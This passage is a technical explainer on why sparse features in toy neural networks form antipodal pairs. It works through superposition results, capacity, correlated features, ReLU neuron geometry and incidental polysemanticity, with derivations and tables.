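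In McGrath's solution, the best weights changed smoothly with sparsity in part of the diagram, and he offered this as the explanation for a blurred area where the three outcomes meet. The switch between the pair and the confused solution still appeared to be discontinuous. With equal importances and no biases, the pair does slightly better with weights of about ±1.06 than with ±1, which moves the crossing from 0.57 to about 0.58.

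Other researchers reproduced the basic results. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions, so the boundaries are specific to this model. The abrupt change also does not carry over directly to models with many features. Guo and colleagues trained models with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow models, the features fell into two groups, one with substantial directions and one with almost none. As the hidden layer grew wider, the share of features represented rose continuously to 100%.

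### Wide separation is a consequence

The loss contains no term for the distance between activations, so a network does not put two features at +1 and −1 to maximise that distance, although this common explanation describes the result fairly well. If training rewarded distance, W = [3, −3] would be better than W = [1, −1], since it places the two features three times as far apart. It is far worse, because every reading comes out nine times too large.

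The distance also doesn't explain when pairs appear. With W = [1, −1], French alone gives +1 and dogs alone give −1 for any value of p, so the separation is the same for common and rare features. Yet the pair is better than the alternative at p = 0.05 and worse at p = 0.9, because the features cancel each other more often at p = 0.9.

Linear models are a good control because they could use the same weights and separate the features in the same way. Elhage and colleagues found that a linear model stores only as many features as it has dimensions, starting with the most important. With one dimension and two independent features of unequal importance, it keeps the more important one. If the features are identical, all unit-length directions are equally good for the linear model, including [0.71, −0.71]. Training could end there by chance, but the model would gain nothing from the opposite signs,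 since each feature would have an R² of only 1/2.

In a related model, two features can share a dimension without any preference for opposite signs. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied networks that compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons, each of which squares its input. With two features and one neuron, W = [1, 1] produces x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, and W = [1, −1] produces x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂. The unwanted last term has the same size in both cases. Because the features are independent and average zero, the average loss is also the same, even though [1, −1] separates the features as much as possible.

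Sharing still depends on sparsity in that model. Scherlis and colleagues show that it lowers the loss only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. For a feature with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then takes the values +a and −a equally often, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which is above 3 when p is below 1/3. As in the ReLU model, sharing lowers the loss when errors from features that occur together are rare enough. With the ReLU, opposite signs work better because it removes false readings on one side of zero but not the other.

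The finding that linear models gain nothing from pairs holds for independent features but can fail for correlated ones. Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU models on twelve features correlated in a ring, so each feature tended to occur with its neighbours. The linear model kept the main directions of variation in the data, which arranged the features in a circle. The ReLU model did the same when its hidden layer was narrow, but formed antipodal pairs when the layer had six to ten dimensions.

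In the extreme case with only two features, their values always add up to 1, so x₂ = 1 − x₁. A linear model with weights of 0.71 and −0.71 and both biases at 1/2 then reconstructs both features perfectly from one dimension, without a ReLU. The two directions are exact opposites, but the data contain only one varying quantity, which x₁ and x₂ measure in opposite directions. This solution therefore represents a bipolar feature rather than an antipodal pair.

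## 2022 to 2026: when pairs form and which features are paired

With two features and one dimension, each feature has only one possible partner. A larger model can leave a feature out, give it its own dimension, pair it with any other feature, or place it in a group that shares several dimensions.

### The plateau at one half

Elhage and colleagues trained their model with a 30-dimensional hidden layer on 400 features. The features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and only the sparsity changed between runs. The model's weight matrix W has one column Wᵢ for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction.

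To count the features that the model represents, they used the squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖², which is the sum of the squared weights, or equivalently the sum of the squared column lengths. A represented feature has a column of length close to 1 and an ignored one has a column of length close to 0, so ‖W‖² is roughly the number of represented features. With m hidden dimensions, m/‖W‖² is then the number of dimensions per represented feature.

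As the features become sparser, the ratio of dimensions to represented features falls, levelling off at 1 and again at 1/2. At the second plateau, the 30 dimensions hold about 60 features, which Elhage and colleagues found come in antipodal pairs. The pairs persist over a wide range of sparsity. This pattern changes little with model size as long as the features far outnumber the dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features represented.

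Geometry explains why the plateau is at 60 features. The ReLU removes a false reading only if it is negative, so the model can read every feature exactly when it occurs alone, as long as no two directions are less than 90° apart. A plane has room for at most four such directions, because five would leave at least one gap of 72° or less. In general, m dimensions have room for at most 2m, and only m antipodal pairs at right angles to one another reach that limit. Antipodal pairs therefore let the model store as many features as possible without making errors when only one is active.

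Importance affects which features end up in pairs. In a smaller model with 20 features and five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions first, initially in antipodal pairs, and the most important ones gradually followed. This fits the earlier result that a pair adds (I₁ + I₂)p²/6 to the loss, where I₁ and I₂ are the importances of the two features. If three features have to fit into two dimensions using one pair, pairing the two least important gives the lowest loss.

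### Fractions of a dimension

The ratio m/‖W‖² is an average, so it can hide differences between features. Elhage and colleagues therefore defined the dimensionality of a single feature as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature. The denominator projects every feature, including the feature itself, onto its direction and adds up the squares. For W = [1, −1], the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each member of the pair has D = 1/2. A feature with a dimension of its own has D = 1, and an ignored feature has D = 0.

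The same calculation gives the values for other regular shapes, with the directions pointing from the centre to the corners.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 (three times) | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 (twice) | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2/5 |

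When Elhage and colleagues plotted D for each feature in the 400-feature models, the points clustered at these fractions and at 3/8, which corresponds to eight features in three dimensions. Some shapes are combinations of simpler ones. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a double pyramid on a triangular base, which combines a triangle in one plane with a pair along the perpendicular axis. The average D for this shape is 3/5, but the plot has points at 2/3 for the triangle's features and 1/2 for the pair's. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is at least partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

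Scherlis and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "capacity". They point out that it equals the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout, so the 1/2 for a pair is the same 1/2 that limited the best linear readout of French. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. (The word has other uses too: Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that the literature describes as capacity.)

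Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for the dog feature than for the French feature, moving some from French to dogs lowers the loss. At the optimum, a little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension (D = 1) if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this once it has one. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less. Features share dimensions only when capacity has diminishing returns, as it does for sparse features in the models the researchers studied. With increasing returns, every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

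The budget argument explains why many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1, but not why there is a plateau at 1/2. In Scherlis and colleagues' own model, which computes a weighted sum of squared features, capacity changes smoothly from 0 to 1 when features are sparse enough. They trace the difference to blocks, which are groups of features that overlap with one another but with nothing outside the group. An antipodal pair is a block of two features in one dimension. The 2022 model tends to form many small blocks, while in the model with squares all the shared features form one large block.

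A large block can divide capacity in any proportion, but the division fixes the relative lengths of the feature directions. This constraint doesn't matter in the model with squares, because the squares of its best lengths are already proportional to capacity. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that it would be too restrictive for the 2022 model, whereas separate small blocks can each have whatever length works best. The difference matters for interpretability because one can rotate the axes of a model with small blocks so that each axis carries only a few features, which is impossible with a large block.

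### The advantage of a single partner

When a feature in a pair is active, only its partner can disturb its readout. At p = 0.05, the partner is active 5% of the time. In a triangle, two other features can interfere, and at least one of them is active 9.75% of the time. In a pentagon, four can interfere, and at least one is active 18.5% of the time. Elhage and colleagues note that having few interfering features makes it less likely that several errors add up on the same input.

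Collisions are rarer in a pair than in a triangle but more severe, because the partner subtracts its full value from the readout, while a neighbour in a triangle subtracts only half. Suppose a plane holds three equally important features, each active with a very small probability p and with values spread evenly over [0, 1] when active. If two of them form a pair and the third has its own dimension, the loss is p²/3. In a triangle, any two features can collide. If their values are a and b, the first readout is too low by the smaller of a and b/2, and the square of this error averages 1/16. Each of the three possible collisions affects two readouts, so the total loss is 6p²/16, or 3p²/8.

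The pair plus a single feature is therefore slightly better here, although Elhage and colleagues describe the triangle as the optimal arrangement for three such features. For on/off features, the triangle is better. Its loss is 3p²/2, compared with 2p² for the pair, because the two features in a pair cancel completely when both are active. The best shape can therefore depend on how the feature values vary, even when sparsity and importance stay the same.

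### Beyond the plateau

If features are sparse enough, collisions are rare, and the limit of 2m features adds more to the loss than collisions do. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied the extreme case, in which every input has exactly one active feature, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. For six features in two dimensions, two antipodal pairs at right angles represent four features perfectly and leave out the other two. The loss is about 0.111, compared with 0.069 for a regular pentagon and 0.048 for a hexagon.

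The pentagon and the hexagon both have positive overlaps, so they need negative biases. In the pentagon, the best length for each direction is 1.17 and the best bias is −0.28. A feature at full strength produces a false reading of 0.42 in each of its two nearest neighbours, which the bias reduces to 0.14. The feature's own reading is 1.09, close to the correct value of 1. But the bias erases any feature with a value below about 0.2. Two antipodal pairs, with length 1 and bias 0, have none of these errors, but they leave out two features.

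Unequal sparsity can restore antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues placed five features in two dimensions at p = 0.05, which gave a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the pentagon stretched as the other directions moved towards the rare one. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out.

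The arrangement in a trained model also depends on how training proceeds. Chen and colleagues started training runs near the two-pair arrangement to watch the model leave it. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the arrangement often changed from two pairs to a pentagon. They never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon has the lower loss.

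They compared these runs with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it fits n training examples. Bayesian learning favors the arrangement with the lowest nL + λ log n, where L is the loss and λ measures the arrangement's complexity. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon but a higher complexity (8.5 against 7). Since the loss term grows faster with n, the hexagon should be favored once there are enough examples. The theory predicted a switch at about 600 examples, and sampling showed one between 600 and 700. Antipodal pairs in a trained network therefore don't prove that pairs were the best solution for its data. The network may have had too little data for a more complex arrangement, or training may have stopped before reaching one.

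### How features get their partners

When all features are independent, equally sparse and equally important, swapping partners between pairs leaves the loss unchanged. A feature for French might pair with one for dogs in one training run and with one for legal language in the next, depending on the random starting weights, so the pairing carries no information about meaning. If the frequencies differ, the loss is lowest when common features are paired with rare ones, because this minimises the total number of collisions, but the pairing is still unrelated to meaning.

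Correlation changes this. Suppose two equally important features are each active with probability p, and both are active on a fraction q of inputs. An antipodal pair makes errors only on those shared inputs, so its loss is q/3. Placing the two side by side, as in McGrath's "confused" solution, gives a loss of p/3 − q/4, because each output is the average of the two values. Dropping one feature gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, whatever q is. The table gives the losses at p = 0.05.

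| How often the features occur together | Antipodal pair | Side by side | Drop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (q = 0) | 0 | 0.0167 | 0.0160 |
| As often as chance gives (q = 0.0025) | 0.0008 | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| Always (q = 0.05) | 0.0167 | 0.0042 | 0.0160 |

Anticorrelated features are ideal to pair, because two features that never occur together cause no error. If two features always occur together, pairing them is worse than dropping one. Pairing gives a lower loss than the side-by-side arrangement when q is below 4p/7, meaning that each feature is active on fewer than about 57% of the inputs that contain the other. Even quite strongly correlated features could therefore form a pair if they had only one dimension and there were no other features to pair them with. A larger model could usually lower the loss by pairing each with a different feature.

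Elhage and colleagues used two kinds of feature set to test the effect of correlation. In a correlated set, a single random draw makes the features either all zero or all active, and each active feature then takes its own random value between 0 and 1. They compare these features to fur, ears and eyes, which appear together in pictures of animals. In an anticorrelated set, all the features are zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise one randomly chosen feature is active and the rest are zero.

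"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) used small models with two hidden dimensions so that the feature directions could be drawn in a plane. With two anticorrelated sets of two features, the members of each set pointed in opposite directions. With two correlated sets of two, the members of each set were at right angles, which left each feature opposite a feature from the other set. With three correlated sets of two, which are too many for this arrangement, the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each set next to each other.

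If the features in the hexagon experiment are active more often, the two members of a set can merge into a single direction. The model then stores their sum and discards their difference, the reverse of an antipodal pair, which stores the difference h = x₁ − x₂. No sets merged when p was below about 0.05, and all three merged when it was above about 0.25.

The preference for right angles also held in a larger model with ten hidden dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles, even though the model had twice as many features as dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks behave this way, features active on a particular kind of input may interfere very little with one another.

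The clearest example of correlated features forming pairs has six features in three dimensions, divided into two correlated sets of three. Training often arranged the features as an octahedron, which consists of three antipodal pairs at right angles, and each pair contained one feature from each set. Of the 15 ways to divide six features into three pairs, six match every feature with one from the other set. Those six have the same loss, so the data determine which set a feature's partner comes from, but not which member of that set it is.

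One could test for polysemantic neurons by training several models and looking for feature combinations that appear in only one of them. This would work if features shared neurons at random, but Elhage and colleagues point out that correlations between features make the groupings less random. Two features could share an axis in several models just because they seldom occur together, so a repeated pairing is weak evidence for a single bipolar feature.

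### When opposites in meaning should pair

On this account, features with opposite meanings should pair only if they are also mutually exclusive in the data. "Pressure too high" and "pressure too low" are good candidates when there is a single reading, because it cannot be both. "Hot" and "cold" often appear in the same weather report or recipe, so features that record whether a passage contains these words are likely to be positively correlated. The toy models would place such features at right angles or side by side.

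Whether two features exclude each other can depend on how much text they describe. A single word cannot be both "hot" and "cold", so features for the current word exclude each other even when features for the whole passage do not. But "hot" also excludes every other word in the vocabulary, so exclusion alone doesn't explain why it would be paired with "cold" rather than an unrelated word like "carburettor".

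For rare features, the advantage of perfect exclusion is also very small. At p = 0.01, storing two independent features as a pair adds about 0.00003 to the loss, compared with 0.0033 for dropping one of them. A pair of mutually exclusive features adds nothing, a further reduction of only 0.00003. A rare feature therefore has many nearly perfect partners, most of them unrelated to it. Antonyms should form pairs reliably only when they exclude each other and other suitable partners are scarce.

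Opposites can also lie at two ends of an axis because the network calculates with the quantity that varies between them. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether a property is present, from value-coding features, which hold a number that a linear function can read. They trained a small network to tell the relative position of two US cities, such as whether one is north-west of the other. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations between cities for the network to use.

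The network still learned something like a map. Prieto and colleagues trained a linear probe that recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When they removed everything except the coordinates from the city vectors, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed only the coordinates, it fell to 22.4%. North and south are opposite ends of a bipolar feature here because the task requires latitude. The tendency to pair features that rarely occur together did not create this feature.

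Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a geometric pattern matches which features occur together in the data. If it does, the pattern may come from superposition, and if it doesn't, the network may be storing a value it needs for the task. The check works well for the cities but is less decisive for pressure readings, because the two extremes never occur together in the data and are also the ends of a useful scale.

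### Correlations in real text

The correlated feature sets used in 2022 were artificial, and real correlations are less regular. Prieto and colleagues trained the same type of model on data from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 frequent words each chunk contained, so each word is an on/off feature. The features are known exactly, but their correlations come from real text.

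In this data, interference can improve reconstruction. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions, and the model can barely reconstruct one of these words when it appears without the others. When related words are present, their positive overlaps raise the reading towards the correct value, and R² on new data is above 0.5. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the chunks that contained "Beatles". If the related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress much of the false reading.

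Two conditions favour such overlaps, which are the opposite of what an antipodal pair needs. The first is a narrow hidden layer. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, related words formed clear clusters, which weakened at 800 dimensions. The second is weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, which brought the clusters back at 800 dimensions. Storing d features as antipodal pairs requires ‖W‖² to be about d. Storing only the m main directions of variation in the data requires it to be only m, which is half as much when there are twice as many features as dimensions.

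The ratio m/‖W‖² can be read as dimensions per feature only when each column of W has a length close to 0 or 1. A model that stores the main directions of variation has a ratio of 1, as if every feature had its own dimension, even though its feature directions may overlap a great deal.

The synthetic ring of twelve features, representing the months, combines the two strategies. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, each month is active on about 36% of inputs. Two opposite months would both be active on about 13% of inputs if they were independent, but in this data they are both active on only about 0.5%. Pairing opposite months therefore causes little interference, even though the features are not sparse.

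The ReLU model switched from a circle to pairs at six hidden dimensions, the minimum that twelve features need if no two directions are to overlap positively. With fewer dimensions, some false readings are unavoidable. In this example, the pairs lasted until the model had twelve dimensions, when each month had its own.

The months also form a circle in the model of real text, but this is not evidence of antipodal pairs. Prieto and colleagues found the circle with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions of greatest variation, and they plotted only two such directions from a 1,000-dimensional space. The method also normally subtracts the average of the month directions first. January and July can therefore be on opposite sides of the plot even if their full directions are far from negatives of each other.

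Both strategies appeared within one model of the text. With 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed a non-linear one. The ReLU filtering that antipodal pairs depend on therefore still matters when correlations are realistic. Those 4,073 words may not form pairs, however, because many other arrangements also need a ReLU. Prieto and colleagues describe their setting as deliberately simple and have no complete theory of when each strategy prevails.

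### Other losses, other outputs and signed features

The preference for opposite signs depends on the penalty for reading a feature that is absent. The 2022 loss weights errors on absent and present features equally. If it counted only present features, any number of features could share a direction, and the model would still read each one correctly whenever it occurred alone. The limit of 2m would then not apply, and there would be no reason for a plateau at 1/2.

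The output function also affects whether pairs form. Pairs have no special advantage with a linear output, because there is no benefit to storing independent features in the same unit, or with a squared output, because squaring makes the two signs equivalent. Scherlis and colleagues compared squares, ReLU and GELU in both their own model and the 2022 model. In their own model, all three functions gave a sharp switch between ignored and fully represented features at low sparsity and a smoother change at high sparsity. The large region with capacity close to 1/2 was characteristic of the 2022 model, which has to return each feature separately, whereas their model adds its outputs together before it computes the loss. The task therefore shapes the geometry as well as the activation function does.

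A feature x that takes both signs, such as sentiment, equals its positive part, ReLU(x), minus its negative part, ReLU(−x). At most one of these parts is nonzero, so they are perfectly anticorrelated. A model that has to output the two parts separately can store them as [1, −1] without error. The hidden value is then x, so the pair of parts and the single bipolar feature are the same representation.

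If the model instead has to return x as one number through a ReLU, it loses the negative values. For their experiments with values between −1 and 1, Elhage and colleagues trained the model to output the absolute value of x rather than x itself. They suggest that one could analyse that model by treating the positive and negative parts of x as separate features.

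## From shared dimensions to shared neurons

The two features in each of the 2022 antipodal pairs share a dimension, which need not line up with any single neuron. To see how such pairs affect someone interpreting a network one neuron at a time, we have to change the model so that individual coordinates matter.

### Rotating the hidden layer

The hidden layer in the model of Elhage and colleagues has no activation function, so we can rotate it freely. Let O be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which OᵀO is the identity. Replacing W with OW changes the hidden activations, but the outputs depend on the weights only through WᵀW, and

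(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW.

The rotated model gives the same output for every input, so it has the same loss. With one hidden dimension, O can only be 1 or −1, and the pair always lies along the single coordinate. With more dimensions, the pair's axis can point anywhere. In a 30-dimensional layer, a pair in a random direction has a typical weight of about 0.18 (1/√30) on each coordinate.

Here are two antipodal pairs in two dimensions, before and after an anticlockwise rotation by 45°.

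| Feature | Direction before | Direction after |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Dogs | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Legal language | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Recipes | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

After the rotation, the first coordinate is positive for French and recipes and negative for dogs and legal language. From this coordinate alone, we can't tell whether French is paired with dogs or with legal language. We need both coordinates to see that its partner is dogs, because French and dogs have opposite signs on each.

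Conversely, in the example from the start, French had the direction (0.71, 0.71) and dogs (−0.71, 0.71). Both coordinates respond to both features, but Shi and colleagues don't count the features as superposed because their directions are at right angles. Opposite signs on one coordinate are therefore not enough to establish an antipodal pair.

### What a ReLU does to the negative side

Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged if something about the network makes its coordinate axes special. An activation function on the hidden layer does this, and so does a penalty on the size of each hidden activation. They chose to add a ReLU, which gives

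h = ReLU(Wx) and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The rotated code for French and dogs no longer works in this model. A text about a dog gives (−0.71, 0.71) before the ReLU and (0, 0.71) after it, so the readouts for French and dogs are both 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. The unrotated code, with one feature per neuron, is still exact, so it now has a lower loss than the rotated code.

Now give one neuron an input weight of +1 for French and −1 for dogs. It outputs max(0, French − dogs).

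| French | Dogs | French − dogs | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |

An input with a dog but no French gives the same output as one with neither, so no later layer can recover the dog from this neuron. The dog feature can only lower the output for French when both are present. With a single neuron, the weights [1, −1] are therefore worse than [1, 0], which doesn't detect dogs either but keeps them from affecting the output for French.

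There is a way around this. If the neuron has a bias of 1, its output is ReLU(French − dogs + 1), which is 1 when neither feature is present, 2 for French and 0 for dogs. The output layer can recover French as ReLU(h − 1) and dogs as ReLU(1 − h). The antipodal pair is back, in a neuron that never goes below zero, because the baseline has moved from 0 to 1. (The pair still fails when both features are active, because the output returns to 1.)

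When Elhage and colleagues allowed biases in the hidden layer, training made them all positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear. Without hidden biases, a model with enough features imitated a positive bias by averaging over many features. They consider this a serious weakness of the set-up, because the task is only to copy the input and the hidden ReLU interferes with that. It is also a reason not to assume that only increases in a ReLU neuron's activation are meaningful. If a neuron is normally active, a drop towards zero can represent a feature, which a list of the neuron's highest activations would not show.

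To avoid the problem, Elhage and colleagues used a very small model with ten features and five neurons. Each feature was 0.75 times as important as the one before. These models were hard to train, so they trained 1,000 for each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, many neurons represented a single feature. More neurons became polysemantic as features grew sparser, and some models contained both kinds. Whether a neuron represents one feature or several can therefore depend on the data as well as the architecture.

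### Two neurons for two signs

A layer of ReLU neurons that are off by default needs two neurons to keep both signs of a quantity. One computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). For x = −0.6 they output 0 and 0.6. A later layer can subtract the second output from the first to recover −0.6, or add them to get the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Elhage and colleagues trained their next model to compute this sum. The features are still sparse, but their values now range from −1 to 1. The hidden layer has ReLU neurons, and its input and output weights are now separate. The model needs the ReLU to compute an absolute value, so training does not favor solutions that bypass it.

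With three features and six neurons, training produced the arrangement one would write by hand, in which each feature has one neuron for its positive side and another for its negative side. Each feature here is a single quantity that can be positive or negative, but both sides appear as positive activations of different neurons.

Storing two separate features this way has no advantage. A ReLU(x) neuron and a ReLU(−x) neuron could together store French minus dogs, but the same two neurons could store French and dogs separately, and would then represent them correctly when both occur. An antipodal pair is attractive because it saves a dimension, but storing one in ReLU neurons that rest at zero takes two neurons, so it saves nothing.

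Neurons can still share features in other ways. Elhage and colleagues trained the absolute-value model with 100 features and 40 neurons, making each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. At two neurons per feature, the model has room for 20 features without sharing, and the twenty-first is only about 1% as important as the first. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. Once features were sparse enough, the model represented more features than it had neurons and computed usable approximations to their absolute values, even though individual neurons mixed several features. This is stronger than showing that features can be stored together, because the network transforms them while they share neurons. The experiment doesn't measure how much computation sharing adds, since changing the sparsity also changes the task, and losses on different tasks aren't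 comparable.

At intermediate sparsity, many neurons stayed pure while a few became highly polysemantic, and the most important features tended to have pure neurons. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. If a neuron's weights are 1 and 0.3, any activation above 0.3 requires the primary feature to be active, because feature values never exceed 1 in size. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would think this neuron responds to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues note that this resembles neurons in language models that look interpretable at high activations but respond to other things at lower ones. Here the secondary features produce low positive activations, so a search for negative activations would miss them.

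### Asymmetric superposition

Elhage and colleagues closely examined one absolute-value model and found two cases of a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. The pattern involves two features, a and b, which can each be positive or negative.

In a symmetric version, a neuron has input weights [1, −1] and output weights [1, 1]. It computes ReLU(a − b) and adds the result to both outputs. The neuron is active when a is positive and also when b is negative, so it could handle one side of each feature. But a = 1 also produces a false reading of 1 for b, and b = −1 does the same for a.

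The asymmetric version has input weights [2, −1/2] and output weights [1/2, 2]. The neuron computes h = ReLU(2a − b/2), then adds h/2 to the output for a and 2h to the output for b.

| Input | h | Added to output for a | Added to output for b | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 and 0 |
| a = 0, b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

The true readings are still right, because each output weight undoes the corresponding input weight. In the false readings, the error that b causes in a has shrunk from 1 to 0.25, while the error that a causes in b has grown from 1 to 4. Taken alone, this change would make things much worse, since the total squared error rises from 2 to about 16.

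A second neuron makes this arrangement worthwhile by cancelling the large error in b. It is active when a is positive and has a strongly negative output weight for b. If it subtracts, say, 6 when a = 1, the total for b is 4 − 6 = −2, which the output ReLU turns into the correct 0. Only the small error of 0.25 that b causes in a remains.

The inhibition causes an error when a = 1 and b = −1 together. The shared neuron then adds 5 to the output for b, the second neuron subtracts 6, and the model misses b entirely. But a missed feature adds at most 1 to the squared error, compared with 16 for a false reading of 4, and both features are rarely active at once. As in the antipodal pair, the model avoids a false positive on common inputs but misses a feature on rare ones.

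The second neuron must also serve another purpose. Otherwise, it could represent the positive side of a itself, which would leave the first neuron to b and remove the interference completely. Elhage and colleagues could not explain every weight in the model this way, and suspect that the rest act as small biases under particular conditions.

The input weight on b is −1/2, but b is negative when this weight matters, so their product is positive and b raises the neuron's activation just as a does. Both features sit on the same side of zero, as the cats and cars did in GoogLeNet, so this isn't an antipodal pair. If b could only be positive, like French or dogs, the same weight would inhibit the neuron. Input weights with opposite signs therefore don't prove that a neuron represents two features at opposite signs of its activation.

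### Features that share a unit by chance

In the cases so far, features shared dimensions because there were more features than dimensions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) describes another cause, incidental polysemanticity, in which two features end up on the same unit by chance even though there are enough units for every feature to have its own.

The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* uses a model close to the one from 2022. It has n features and at least as many hidden units, m, with the same weights for writing and reading, no biases and a ReLU on the outputs. The two important changes are that each training input contains exactly one active feature, with value 1, and that the loss includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

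The hidden layer has no activation function, so its units are not neurons in the strict sense and can be positive or negative. The L1 penalty still gives the layer a privileged basis, because the penalty is lowest when each feature uses a single unit. For example, a feature direction of length 1 along a coordinate axis has an L1 norm of 1, while the equally long direction (0.71, 0.71) has one of about 1.41.

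Training starts from small random weights. For feature i, with direction Wᵢ, three forces then act on the weights:

- a pull towards length 1, which increases each weight in proportion to its size, by (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) times the weight;
- the L1 penalty, which moves every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, λ;
- a push away from any other feature direction at less than 90°.

If we ignore the third for now, a weight grows if its absolute value is above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) and shrinks if it is below. With λ = 0.001 and 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.2 gains 0.002 from the pull and loses 0.001 to the penalty, while a weight of 0.05 gains only 0.0005 and loses the same 0.001. As the smaller weights shrink to zero, the length of Wᵢ gets closer to 1, which raises the threshold, until only one weight is left. This takes training time on the order of 1/λ. The remaining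 weight is usually the one that was largest at the start.

Two features can have their largest starting weight on the same unit. If the weights have the same sign, each feature causes a positive false reading of the other. Training then pushes both weights toward zero, and one or both soon reach it, so any feature that loses its weight has to use another unit. The report calls this a malign collision. In a benign collision, the signs are opposite, so the overlap is negative and the output ReLU removes the false reading. Both features then stay on the unit as an antipodal pair.

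The chance that two given features start out largest on the same unit is 1/m, and half of those collisions have opposite signs. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared units is about

(n²/2) · (1/m) · (1/2) = n²/(4m).

The team tested the estimate with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 hidden units. The number of polysemantic units fell in proportion to 1/m, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The last row of the table extends the formula beyond the widths they tested.

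| Hidden units | Estimated shared units | Shared units needed to fit 256 features |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0 |

At 256 units, the estimate puts half of all the features in pairs. If every feature is stored, 64 units hold two features each and another 64 are empty.

### Lack of room or lack of luck

The capacity and chance explanations are compatible, and Lecomte and colleagues present the chance explanation as an addition to the capacity one. Their predictions differ most clearly as a layer gets wider. If features share units only because dimensions are scarce, there is no reason for pairs to form once 1,000 equally important features have 1,000 dimensions. If features share units by chance, a layer of 1,000 units would still have about 250 pairs. Bringing the expected number down to one would take about 250,000 units, so widening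 the layer is not a practical way to remove these pairs.

The two explanations also differ on whether sharing helps the model. If a pair saves a dimension, it lowers the loss by making room for another feature, so removing the pair should make the model worse. A pair that formed by chance doesn't free any space the model needed. When two features never occur together, storing them as a pair works as well as giving each its own unit, and the starting weights determine which arrangement forms.

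That depends heavily on the artificial data, in which features never occur together, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Incidental polysemanticity*. If they sometimes did, a pair would make errors that separate units avoid, and the reader expected far fewer pairs, perhaps none. A coauthor agreed that the assumption matters but replied that most unrelated features occur together only very rarely.

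Suppose two features already form an antipodal pair on one unit, and a small change gives one of them a weight of ε on an empty unit. The overlap between their directions shrinks by about ε²/2, while the penalty grows by about λε. For small ε, the added penalty outweighs the benefit of less overlap, so gradient descent would not break up the pair, even though occasional joint activity makes it the worse solution. If joint activity reduces the number of pairs, it must do so before they form, while each feature is still spread over many units. An experiment that varied how often features occur together would show how large this effect is.

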